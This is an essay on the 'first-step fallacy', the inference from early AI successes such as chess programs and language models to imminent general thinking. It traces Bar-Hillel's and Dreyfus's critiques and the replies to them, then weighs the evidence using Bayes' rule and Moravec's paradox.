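# The first-step fallacy: does progress on language tasks show that machines will soon think?

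## The inference and why critics call it a fallacy

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) research say people commit the first-step fallacy when they see a program succeed at a task that had been beyond computers and conclude that machines are on the way to thinking as people do and will soon get there. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described this reasoning as a mistake in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized the name. Because people still dispute whether it is a mistake, I call the reasoning the "first-step inference" and use "fallacy" only for the critics' verdict.

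A recent example is GPT-3, an OpenAI program that could write passable English on almost any subject. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) reports that people called it a "step toward general intelligence". Her source for the phrase is dated 2019, a year before GPT-3 came out, so the words may first have described an earlier system. She compares the claim with similar ones about older systems. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, in much the same words.

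GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train such models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Deep Blue was a narrow system, which did well at one kind of task and which nobody could have used for another without rebuilding it. Both supposedly brought us closer to general thinking, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems of many kinds about as well as a capable adult does. This ability is judged by what a system does, and whether the system would also be conscious is a separate question.

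That definition depends heavily on the word "unfamiliar". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a 2021 workshop at which the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". An insect larva can be competent at a task without grasping its purpose, whereas a person whose usual method fails can stand back and choose another. Dennett wanted comprehension as well as performance, and comprehension is harder to test, but the useful part here is his emphasis on problems that have no ready method.

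Written out in full, the first-step inference runs like this:

1. A machine has succeeded at a task that no machine could do before.
2. The task lies on a path that leads to general thinking.
3. Machines that have come this far along the path will reach the end of it.
4. At the present rate of progress, the end is near.
5. Therefore machines will soon be capable of general thinking.

In this form the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first four lines must accept the last. But only the first line reports something people have observed. In ordinary conversation, people state that line and the conclusion and leave out the lines in between. Critics object that nobody has supported those middle lines, though in principle somebody could.

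### Where the name comes from

Bar-Hillel came to the subject through machine translation. He organised the field's first international conference, at MIT in 1952, but eight years later he had turned against its main ambition. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that this goal was not feasible. His statement of the fallacy comes from a critique of a June 1966 meeting, published in the newsletter of a society of AI researchers and quoted at length by Dreyfus (1972) in *What Computers Can't Do*. Bar-Hillel complained that researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time believe that only an exercise in technical skill remains. He thought the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little was "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well. He called this "fallacious thinking"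 but did not name the fallacy in that passage. Elsewhere in the book, Dreyfus credits him with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" and also uses the shorter "first-step fallacy", which became the usual name.

Bar-Hillel made his point about individual tasks, and his favourite example was chess. A program that plays the first six or seven moves well, he told a symposium in 1967, may still play the rest badly. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports that the day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had claimed that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented human with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in public that he seemed to be wrong, then went to MIT and played against the program. It gave the standard reply within a second or so each time, until at the tenth move he played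 something no expert would have recommended. The program then took about a minute and a half and blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

Computer chess has only partly borne him out. Chess programs did get past the opening, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, so at chess a shaky first step did lead to mastery. But Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which supports his argument.

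Dreyfus made the same charge more harshly. He thought Bar-Hillel "too generous", because calling something even an easy first step assumes that further steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Without a reason to believe that, the steps might as well lead away from it. One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English. It cut sentences at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and looked for a set of equations with a solution. Bobrow called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus considered it a trick that gave no evidence "either for or against" machine understanding.

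Bar-Hillel thought that researchers had misjudged how far they still had to go, while Dreyfus denied that anyone had shown their work could lead to thinking machines at all. But his verdict on STUDENT depends on how that program worked. STUDENT relied on algebra to resolve the ambiguities of ordinary English, and a program that managed without it would have been better evidence of progress. His verdict therefore does not automatically apply to every later success with language.

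### Three claims under one name

Critics now use the label against any of the three unstated claims: that the task lies on a path to general thinking, that early success assures final success, and that final success is near. People can hold some of these without the others. Someone might believe that progress on language will eventually lead to machines that think, but expect it to take two centuries.

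Dreyfus objected chiefly to the idea that a continuous path leads from early programs to AI. In a 2012 paper that Mitchell quotes, he defined the fallacy as the claim that AI research has been inching along a continuum from the beginning, with AI at the far end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The monkey does gain height, but trees are only so tall, and climbing them contributes nothing to building a rocket.

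Dreyfus had been making fun of the continuum since 1972, when he wrote a version of an AI manifesto set among fifteenth-century alchemists. The alchemists admit that their work on the baser metals is still at a low level, urge each other on toward the philosopher's stone, and point out that nobody has proved that an insurmountable hurdle stands in the way.

These comparisons illustrate the charge but do not prove it. We know that no tree reaches the moon, but we don't know whether a similar limit keeps programs from thinking. Alchemy is also an awkward comparison, because the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who drew the same parallel in 1977 in a passage that Mitchell quotes, added that the alchemists' practical experience supplied the data from which a science of chemistry could grow.

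Mitchell's version is the first of four fallacies she finds in common assumptions about AI: "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence." She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the whole field is that much further along. Millhouse and colleagues describe her position more modestly in their report, saying that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind a person shows in everyday life, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This version puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a continuum, but leaves open whether one exists. At the workshop, David Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, drew the line differently from Mitchell and was more willing than other speakers to call a system intelligent for its competence in a narrow domain. Dreyfus and Mitchell both name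 common sense as the obstacle that believers in smooth progress overlook.

Dreyfus used the example of a man climbing a hill to argue that early success does not assure final success. The man has no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going, because there may be a serious problem ahead that he has not noticed. Taken literally, this is hard to deny, but early success can make final success more likely without assuring it. A prototype aeroplane that stays up for a hundred yards is some evidence that aeroplanes will work. Dreyfus rejected this weaker inference too, since he held that limited early success gives no valid basis for a prediction. The hill example is not enough to support that larger claim.

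Students are now likely to meet a version of the fallacy that is about speed. *The First-Step Fallacy*, a 2025 lesson by Bergstrom and West on the hype around language models, defines the fallacy as the idea that because recent progress has been surprisingly large, even greater progress must follow in the near future. The lesson opens with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The quotation gives his conclusion without his reasons, so a reader cannot tell from it whether he was merely extending a trend.

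Bergstrom and West expect language models to improve somewhat and then run into trouble, for several reasons. Rare events are missing from the training data, so a self-driving car with millions of miles of training may still hit an overturned truck. Human-written text is running out. And models that learn from the output of other models get worse over the generations, an effect known as model collapse. If these reasons hold, forecasts like Amodei's fail because progress will slow down. The dispute is then about facts, and calling the inference a fallacy adds little. One of their examples is already out of date. They mock the excuse that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better, and the models have since become much better at mathematics.

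### Why language is the favourite first step

A machine that talks impresses nearly everyone, including people who don't play chess and would not be impressed by a chess computer, because people judge one another's thinking through conversation. Examiners question candidates, and doctors question patients after a blow to the head, because nobody can inspect a mind directly and the answers are evidence of how it is working.

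The mathematician Alan Turing based his 1950 test on this habit. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify it. They may ask for a sum, a sonnet or a chess move, so they can test almost any other ability that can be shown in words.

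Language therefore has a peculiar place in the inference. Many people feel that a machine that can converse already thinks, whereas somebody has to argue that chess lies on a path to general thinking. Even Bar-Hillel, a critic of the inference, conceded part of this. According to Forbes, he held that, as far as anyone knows, only humans can converse intelligently, and that nobody knows what makes this possible. That concession makes it harder to dismiss good conversation as a sign that a machine thinks.

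However, most of the successes that make the news are more modest than Turing's game. Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Mitchell lists three that were widely used in 2021, including the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The best machines had outscored the human comparison group, typically paid online workers, on all three, which led to a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She objects that such benchmarks test very limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and that a machine can score well on many of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the items.

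An interrogator who suspects a trick can change the subject, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. "Success at language" can therefore mean anything from a high score on a published test to holding up under hours of open-ended, suspicious questioning. The old charge also fits a language model less well than it fits Deep Blue, because the same network can write a sonnet and then answer a tax question without being rebuilt. Much of the current dispute is about how much that breadth should count.

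### What would make the inference good or bad

The inference is worthless for any task at which machines are equally likely to succeed whether or not general thinking is within reach. Dreyfus believed this about STUDENT's success. A reader might suspect it when a system no longer succeeds after the questions are slightly reworded, or when several earlier successes of the same kind led to nothing further.

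The inference would be weak, but not worthless, if systems on the way to general thinking were somewhat more likely to succeed at language tasks than other systems, and the remaining distance were unknown. For instance, improvement at one task might carry over only to similar tasks, or a system might do brilliantly at some tasks while failing at others that people find no harder.

A strong case would also have to show that the same system can handle many kinds of problems its makers had not prepared it for, including long pieces of real work, and that training on language brings gains well outside language. Even that would mainly support the claim that progress on language is on the path to machines that think. To show that such machines will arrive soon, one would still need a measured rate of progress, some idea of how much remains, and a reason to think the rate will hold.

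## Dreyfus's reasons for expecting an obstacle, and the replies

The middle lines of the first-step inference could be true even if nobody has supported them, so critics would have a much better case if they could point to an obstacle between the early successes and general thinking. Dreyfus believed he could, and he began with the record of AI research, but his main argument is about what it takes to understand an ordinary sentence.

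### Early success, then stagnation

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed four areas of research for the RAND Corporation. In three of them he saw a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. One was chess, where a group at Los Alamos wrote a program in 1956 that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1960 a program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, pioneers of the field, lost to a ten-year-old novice.

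Problem solving also had early success followed by disappointment. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 logic theorems they tried it on. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them, but by the end of 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems of school geometry, forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Machine translation had disappointed its backers too. Pattern recognition, the fourth area, had not had even the easy early success.

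Dreyfus thought the run of disappointments reflected a permanent limit of digital computers, not just the difficulty of the work. Some intelligent activity is simple association, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and some consists of small formal problems, such as noughts and crosses, which have exact rules and few enough possibilities for a machine to search. Computers do well at both. Everyday activity, including the use of language, has no exact rules, and he thought digital computers could not handle it at all. Chess and difficult mathematics have exact rules but far too many possibilities to search, so he expected little progress there either. If he was right, researchers were succeeding at tasks that suit computers and wrongly expecting that success to carry over to the rest.

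The angriest reply came from Papert, the MIT researcher whose claim about a chess program had drawn Bar-Hillel into a game. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a draft memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", complained that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that his references to AI experiments came almost entirely from early papers in anthologies. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Papert also asked how anyone could measure stagnation, since someone who counts only finished machines will mistake a maturing science for a stagnant one. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers of a supersonic airliner work on separate technical problems and could not build an aeroplane by themselves.

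Papert's best point was that even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the day, this would leave open whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do them. Chess supports his point. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, a method that Dreyfus called "counting out" and expected to fail because the possibilities multiply so quickly with each move. Papert had his own work to defend and was often rude, but Dreyfus thanked him, among other critical readers, in the 1972 book.

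When that book came out, its reviewer in The New York Review of Books dismissed the old boasts as "of decreasing relevance to assessing prospects now" and thought it mattered more whether Dreyfus had a general argument that failure was inevitable. The record up to 1965 cannot settle whether failure was inevitable, because progress would have been slow both if there was an impassable obstacle and if the work just needed much more time.

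### The four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus asked why researchers had stayed optimistic despite disappointments, and answered that they relied on four assumptions. He complained that they treated each one as an axiom rather than as a hypothesis to be tested by whether their work succeeded.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons acting as on/off switches. Dreyfus considered this a question for neuroscience and thought the evidence was against it. A neuron does fire in an all-or-nothing way, but that alone doesn't make the brain digital. Each pulse would also have to correspond to a step in processing information. If what matters is the rate of the pulses, the brain is an analogue device, like a slide rule. He added that even a digital brain would give Simon's approach little support, because its neurons might be randomly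 connected and follow no program of the kind Simon was writing.

The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules, so that a program can be a theory of how people think. Dreyfus attributed this assumption to an ambiguity in the word "information". People process information in the everyday sense of taking account of what things mean. But in the technical sense, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, information has nothing to do with meaning, and a page of nonsense can contain as much of it as a meaningful page. So the fact that people process information in the everyday sense does not show that their minds work through bits step by step. Nor is this shown by scientists' ability to describe a process with equations and solve them on a computer, since planets do not solve differential equations to stay in orbit.

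Dreyfus also appealed to experience. In a transcript that Newell and Simon collected, a chess player remarks that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended and only then starts working through moves. He had evidently not checked every piece in turn. Dreyfus said the player "zeroed in" on the rook, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board. Papert answered that we learn little about the mechanism of thinking from the experience of it. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he wrote, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. An engineer who wants a machine to find the rook also need not care how people find it.

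That answer leads to the epistemological assumption, which is weaker than the psychological one and harder to attack. It holds that all knowledge can be expressed in formal terms, and that a computer can use the result to reproduce intelligent behaviour, whether or not people work that way. Dreyfus gives the example of a man on a bicycle who shifts his weight when he starts to fall. An observer could describe what he achieves with a rule: steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rider has never heard of this rule, but a robot might use it.

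Supporters of this assumption could point to physics and linguistics, but Dreyfus thought neither helped them. Physicists might in principle describe a human body as moving matter, but AI researchers wanted programs that worked with facts about the world, and nobody was proposing to calculate a conversation from the motions of the speakers' atoms. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had found formal rules for which sentences are grammatical, but they had done so by leaving out how people use a particular sentence on a particular occasion, which a machine needs to know to converse.

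The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts that one can state without reference to any situation. Dreyfus considered it the deepest of the four, because a computer needs explicit, unambiguous data and he saw no reason to believe that human affairs supply such data. His earlier paper illustrates the problem with chess. A programmer has to define when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether another piece defends it, the stage of the game, who is attacking, and whether a forced mate is possible, but deciding some of these requires already knowing which pieces are in danger. The same problem will surely arise in everyday settings such as a kitchen, since it arises even in chess, where all the rules are known.

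### Why relevance resists rules

Dreyfus's central argument runs through both works, and its steps are these:

1. To understand a sentence, a listener must know which features of the situation are relevant to it.
2. A programmer who wants a computer to understand it must write down those features as facts, together with rules for using them.
3. A rule does not say when to use it. The computer must first recognise that the present situation is one the rule covers.
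4. If it does this by means of more rules, it must recognise when to use those, and so on without end.
5. People do understand sentences, so at some point they must be doing something other than following rules.

In 1965 Dreyfus used the example of the request "stand near me", which may mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" between two scientists at Los Alamos. A programmer might write a rule that in a crowd "near" means within arm's length. The program then needs a rule for recognising a crowd, such as the number of people per square metre. But a packed beach is as dense as a packed street, and a parent there may be happy with a child ten metres away. On the edge of a railway platform, arm's length may be right even when nobody else is there. The programmer can add rules for beaches and platforms, but "near" means something else again if the parent is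 holding a pan of boiling water. Each new rule is sensible, and the program must judge whether each one applies.

One possible solution is to give the machine enough facts in advance. Dreyfus replied with the example of a man betting on a horse. The horse's age, record and jockey are usually enough to decide the bet. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and such things occasionally decide the race. A machine would never finish if it checked every such possibility, but it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person if it ignored them.

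Another way to end the regress is with signals that need no interpretation. A herring gull chick starts to feed at the sight of a red spot, and a computer can respond to a hole in a punched card without any rule about how to read it. Dreyfus accepted this for gulls but doubted that people understand language by responding to fixed signals. His example was the sentence "The idea is in the pen", said during a conversation about promising authors. A program with rules about the sizes of objects and pens would reject the sentence or guess, while a human listener notices that it is odd and understands it anyway. If the programmer adds a rule for interpreting odd sentences, some speaker will break that rule too and still make sense.

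According to Dreyfus, people never start from neutral facts and then look for the relevant ones, because they are already in a situation and already want something. A parent in a crowd is afraid of losing the child, and that fear determines how near the child must stay, without any definition of "near". Needs like this are often vague until something satisfies them, so a programmer can't simply enter them as data. Dreyfus also gave the body a large role. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he thought that people get about in their surroundings through bodily skills they have never analysed, and that this is why they see a meaningful whole before its parts.

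Papert, writing before the 1972 book, thought that Dreyfus habitually mistook his own inability to imagine an algorithm for evidence that there was none. Papert's chief example was searching a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to examine the items one at a time, and concluded that no digital computer could find the relevant fact quickly enough. But if a million names are in alphabetical order, a program can find any one of them in about twenty comparisons by repeatedly halving the list. This seriously weakens the claim that a machine could never search its store of facts in time. It is a weaker reply to the regress argument, because a program that can find any fact quickly still needs a way to select which one to look for.

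The reviewer for The New York Review of Books argued that even if the regress ends, as Dreyfus said, in facts about how people live and what they naturally catch on to, those facts need not be inexplicable. Dreyfus had not made clear whether they belonged to the whole species or differed between societies. Until he showed that nobody could discover them, he had given no reason why an engineer could not build them, or some "weak but adequate version" of them, into a machine. The reviewer also thought it empty to say that computers fail because they cannot tell the essential from the inessential. Telling them apart is a large part of solving a problem, so the explanation only repeats that computers can't solve the problem.

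The horse race example has a different fault. The same reviewer accused Dreyfus of demanding that machines be "unfailingly at least as intelligent as human beings sometimes are". A machine that overlooks the goldenrod may still pick more winners than most people, and Dreyfus admitted that it might beat the average handicapper.

These replies leave Dreyfus with a narrower conclusion than he wanted, but still an important one. Neither a person nor a machine can decide what is relevant by explicit rules alone. This was bad news for the AI of his day, which consisted largely of writing such rules, and he predicted its troubles better than most of the people working in it. From the mid-1970s researchers struggled with what they called the common-sense knowledge problem, which was how to give a program the background knowledge that any child has about objects, people and purposes. Marvin Minsky,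 Papert's colleague and one of Dreyfus's main targets, had hoped that cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts would solve it. But in 1982 he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

### Machines that learn from examples

A language model has no rule for "near", and its developers never write one. Instead, training adjusts the strengths of the connections between simple units in a network so that the network's predictions improve. The computer that runs the network follows rules of arithmetic, none of which concern crowds or beaches. So there are no rules about sentences from which the regress could start. The network's response to "stand near me" results from its training, much as a person's response results from upbringing and habit.

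Dreyfus had more or less conceded this in advance. In 1972 he remarked that a programmer can simulate a network of neurons on a computer, but that the result is "in no sense a heuristic program", the kind Newell and Simon were writing. In 1965 he had quoted with approval Shannon's hope for a computer that would naturally operate in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which Shannon thought might have to be a new type of machine. Developers later got something close to what Shannon described by running networks on digital hardware.

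But Dreyfus thought that learning did not solve the problem. Bar-Hillel had written that only machines able to learn would ever translate well. Dreyfus agreed, but asked how a machine could learn a language. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child who has no language yet cannot tell whether the word means the colour, the shape or the table. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Dreyfus thought that the child finds out by sharing the teacher's activities and some of the teacher's interests, so a machine with no interests could not learn even its first word.

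Dreyfus returned to the question with his brother when neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s. Their 1988 essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, sympathised with the revival. Frank Rosenblatt had built simple learning networks in the 1950s, and they thought the field had dropped his approach too early, partly because of a book by Minsky and Papert that proved less against it than readers supposed. They also suggested that common sense might be a skill learned from a vast number of cases, with no theory behind it. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years learns how they typically behave without learning any physics. If this is right, a system that learns from cases is a better candidate for common sense than a system of rules.

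The brothers nevertheless warned that networks might also face the common-sense problem when they generalize. A network learns from a limited number of examples and must then treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but the examples don't settle what counts as the same type. Suppose an intelligence test asks what comes after 1, 2, 4. Someone who thinks the numbers are doubling will answer 8, and someone who thinks the steps are growing by one will answer 7. Both answers are correct generalizations from the examples. Most people share a sense of which answer is natural, but there is no reason to expect a network to generalize the same way.

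Designers dealt with this by limiting the kinds of generalization a network could make, so that with enough examples it would settle on the one they wanted. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the good sense in such a system came from its designer. The network would do well in the context the designer had in mind but would be unable to adapt to another. They wrote that a network might have to match the human brain in size, architecture and initial connections to generalize as people do. If it was to learn from its own experience, with no trainer telling it which outputs were right, it would also have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could be injured.

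Language models meet hardly any of these requirements. They have no bodies or human needs, their architecture is very different from the brain's, and they learn mostly from text. Yet if a user describes the crowd or the test site at Los Alamos, a current model can give a sensible answer about how far away to stand. It can also explain what "the idea is in the pen" might mean. This would have surprised anyone who had relied on the 1988 essay.

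A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could answer that the models get their sense of relevance from people. People with bodies and needs wrote the text, and what mattered to them affected what they wrote. Developers then train the models further on human judgements of which answers are good. A network could learn a great deal about how parents behave in crowds without being afraid of losing a child. This seems to me the best defence available, but anyone who makes it gives up the original claim, because they admit that a machine can get second-hand much of what Dreyfus thought it could get only by living a human life. They can still suspect that a second-hand sense of relevance will fail in situations the writers never described, but that suspicion has to be settled by testing the models rather than by arguing about rules.

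A strange failure also would not show that the successes were fake. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1973 that there is no reason to expect a machine's mistakes to be related to its successes in the way that a person's are. Someone who misunderstood "stand near me" would probably misunderstand much else, but a machine might make the same mistake and still be good at tax law.

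Neural networks in 1988 were bad at solving problems step by step, and researchers said they were confident of fixing this in time. In their essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus found this too much like the excuses of the 1960s. The researchers turned out to be right, though it took them more than thirty years, and language models now work through long problems in mathematics. Confidence based on an early success is sometimes justified, even when it resembles earlier confidence that was not. To their credit, the brothers had left open the possibility of success, writing that network research might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

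### Whether AI is possible at all

By 2012 Dreyfus was making a bolder claim than the charge of fallacy. In the abstract of a paper from that year, he wrote that there is no reason to think AI is even possible. Someone could accept the charge of fallacy and still be sure, on other grounds, that thinking machines are possible.

Dreyfus himself accepted the main reason for thinking that a machine could be intelligent, which is that people think and are physical systems. In his 1972 introduction he wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with a body and sense organs, would "no doubt" be intelligent. His objection was to digital computers. But the reviewer for The New York Review of Books pointed out that this concession weakened his case. If engineers could build such an organism rather than grow it, they would have to understand how its structure produced its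 behaviour. It was then unclear why, in principle, they could not model that structure on a digital machine, even if the original was analogue.

Dreyfus agreed that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical process that equations describe, but he suspected that the laws of physics rule out a computer powerful enough to simulate a brain. He cited H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. Bremermann's examples, however, were proving theorems and solving problems by searching through possibilities that multiply at every step, which can exhaust a computer of any size. Simulating a brain is a different task, and Dreyfus gave no estimate of the computing power it would require. Without one, Bremermann's limit is no reason for pessimism, because it would allow a computer with the mass of a brain,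 well over a thousand grams, to process more than 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second.

Dreyfus's 2012 claim is therefore too strong if it is about AI in general. It is easier to defend if he meant that the methods of the time gave no reason to expect success, but then it repeats the old charge of fallacy. Rejecting the strong claim also does little to support the first-step inference. The reason for thinking that AI is possible is that people exist, and that was just as good a reason before anyone had built a computer. It has no bearing on whether a program that handles language well is close to general thinking, or even on the way there.

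## How far an early success should raise the odds

Dreyfus held that a limited early success gives no valid basis for a prediction, while many enthusiasts treat it as nearly conclusive. A more moderate view is that it should raise the odds somewhat. By probability theory, how far it should raise them depends on how much more likely the success would be if machines will soon think than if they won't.

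### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of new evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that present methods lead to general thinking within twenty years, and let E be a machine's success on some language task. P(H) is the probability that someone gives to H before hearing of the success, and P(H | E) is the probability they should give it afterwards. To get from one to the other they need to know how likely the success was if H is true, written P(E | H), and how likely it was if H is false, written P(E | not-H). The rule is:

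P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

In words, consider all the ways in which the success could have come about, and ask in what share of them H is true.

Suppose someone initially gives H a probability of 0.10 and thinks a machine has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the task if H is true. (All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.) If the task is so easy that a machine would have a 0.6 chance of succeeding even if H is false, a success raises the probability of H only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 0.14. If the task is so hard that this chance is only 0.1, a success raises the probability of H to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.50.

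If H is true, the success has the same probability, 0.9, in both calculations. The results differ only because of how easily a machine could have done the task by methods that do not lead to general thinking. The 0.9 means little until we compare it with the probability of the success if H is false. Enthusiasts tend to dwell on the 0.9, and they are usually right that any machine on its way to thinking could do the task.

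An easy task can still be useful, because failing it would be strong evidence against H. If the machine had failed, the probability of H would have dropped from 0.10 to below 0.03, a proportionally much bigger change than the rise to 0.14.

People can agree about all of this and still reach very different conclusions, because Bayes' rule doesn't tell them what probability to start with. After a success at the demanding task, someone who began at 0.01 should move to 0.08, and someone who began at 0.50 should move to 0.90. A success might also make it much more likely that the methods will eventually produce machines that think, but only slightly more likely that they will do so within twenty years.

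### Could a machine do it without general thinking?

A success is less impressive if the machine used a shortcut, such as the statistical patterns that Mitchell says machines can exploit in benchmarks. Experimenters can look for shortcuts by altering the questions, but someone who knows only the score cannot tell whether the machine used one.

Researchers can also fit their methods so closely to a chosen task that a result seems to have required more insight than it did. The online essay *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* disagrees with Mitchell on much else, but accepts that the first-step fallacy is real for roughly this reason.

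An early success may also reflect contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data. Even suspected contamination makes a success much weaker evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the answers to the demanding task leaked into the training data, and that a machine trained on the answers is certain to succeed whether or not H is true. The chance of success is then 0.95 if H is true and 0.55 if it is false. Someone who initially gave H a probability of 0.10 should raise it only to 0.16, not to 0.50.

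People often overlook these possibilities because of the names researchers give programs and tests. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. In a 2021 reply to Mitchell, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave "planning" as another example. A game program that searches a tree of possible moves works very differently from a person, who plans in terms of abstractions, but using the same word for both hides the difference.

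A success is more impressive when the same method also does many tasks that nobody built it for. According to *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, the techniques that solved chess carried over to other problems that a program can attack by searching a tree of moves, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, to MuZero, which also learned Atari video games. This breadth is real, but it covers only problems of a similar kind.

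Ngo agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it "misguided" to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt and the model does new cases of the same kind without further training. This ability, which Deep Blue lacked, is relevant to the problem of unfamiliar tasks with little data.

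The strength of Ngo's reply depends on how unfamiliar the tasks were. GPT-3's training text contained a great deal of translation, for example, so a few translated sentences in the prompt may only have shown which familiar task the user wanted. Few-shot learning of a task unlike anything in the training text would be much better evidence.

To quantify GPT-3's breadth, the reviewer guesses that it has 1 per cent of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001 per cent, which puts GPT-3 closer to 100 per cent when counting in factors of ten. The reviewer admits that this heuristic is crude. A larger problem is that giving a program a percentage of general intelligence assumes that it lies on a continuum with general intelligence at the end, which Dreyfus and Mitchell dispute.

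Success at several tasks also matters, because weak pieces of evidence can add up. If a machine succeeded at five tasks as easy as the one with the 0.6 chance, and each success was independent evidence, the probability of H would rise from 0.10 to 0.46. But if any program that manages one of these tasks is bound to manage the others, the five successes count as one, and the probability rises only to 0.14. How far several successes should raise the probability therefore depends largely on whether scores on different tests rise together, and why.

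### Moravec's paradox

Most people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard they would find it themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued against this in 1988, writing that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024) gives two examples in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

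Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at seeing and moving, and people do both so well that they don't notice how hard they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. He thought it was not especially difficult in itself and seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the paradox and the explanation for it. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers seldom discuss these tasks, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. They mostly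 discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

This is a good objection to the claim that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are opposites, but it supports the weaker claim that one is a poor guide to the other. Erdil makes only the weaker claim, writing that the two are at best weakly correlated. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an online post, also makes only the weaker claim. That claim is enough to undermine the first-step inference, because knowing that a task takes people years of study is little help in judging how likely a machine was to do it without general thinking.

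*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies the paradox to whole occupations. It scores 19,000 work tasks from an American database on features such as how much data is available and how much of the skill is tacit, meaning that workers can't put it into words. The results look odd, with management and science most exposed to automation and construction, farming and maintenance least exposed. Because the scores assume the paradox, the ranking shows what would follow if it were true and is not further evidence for it.

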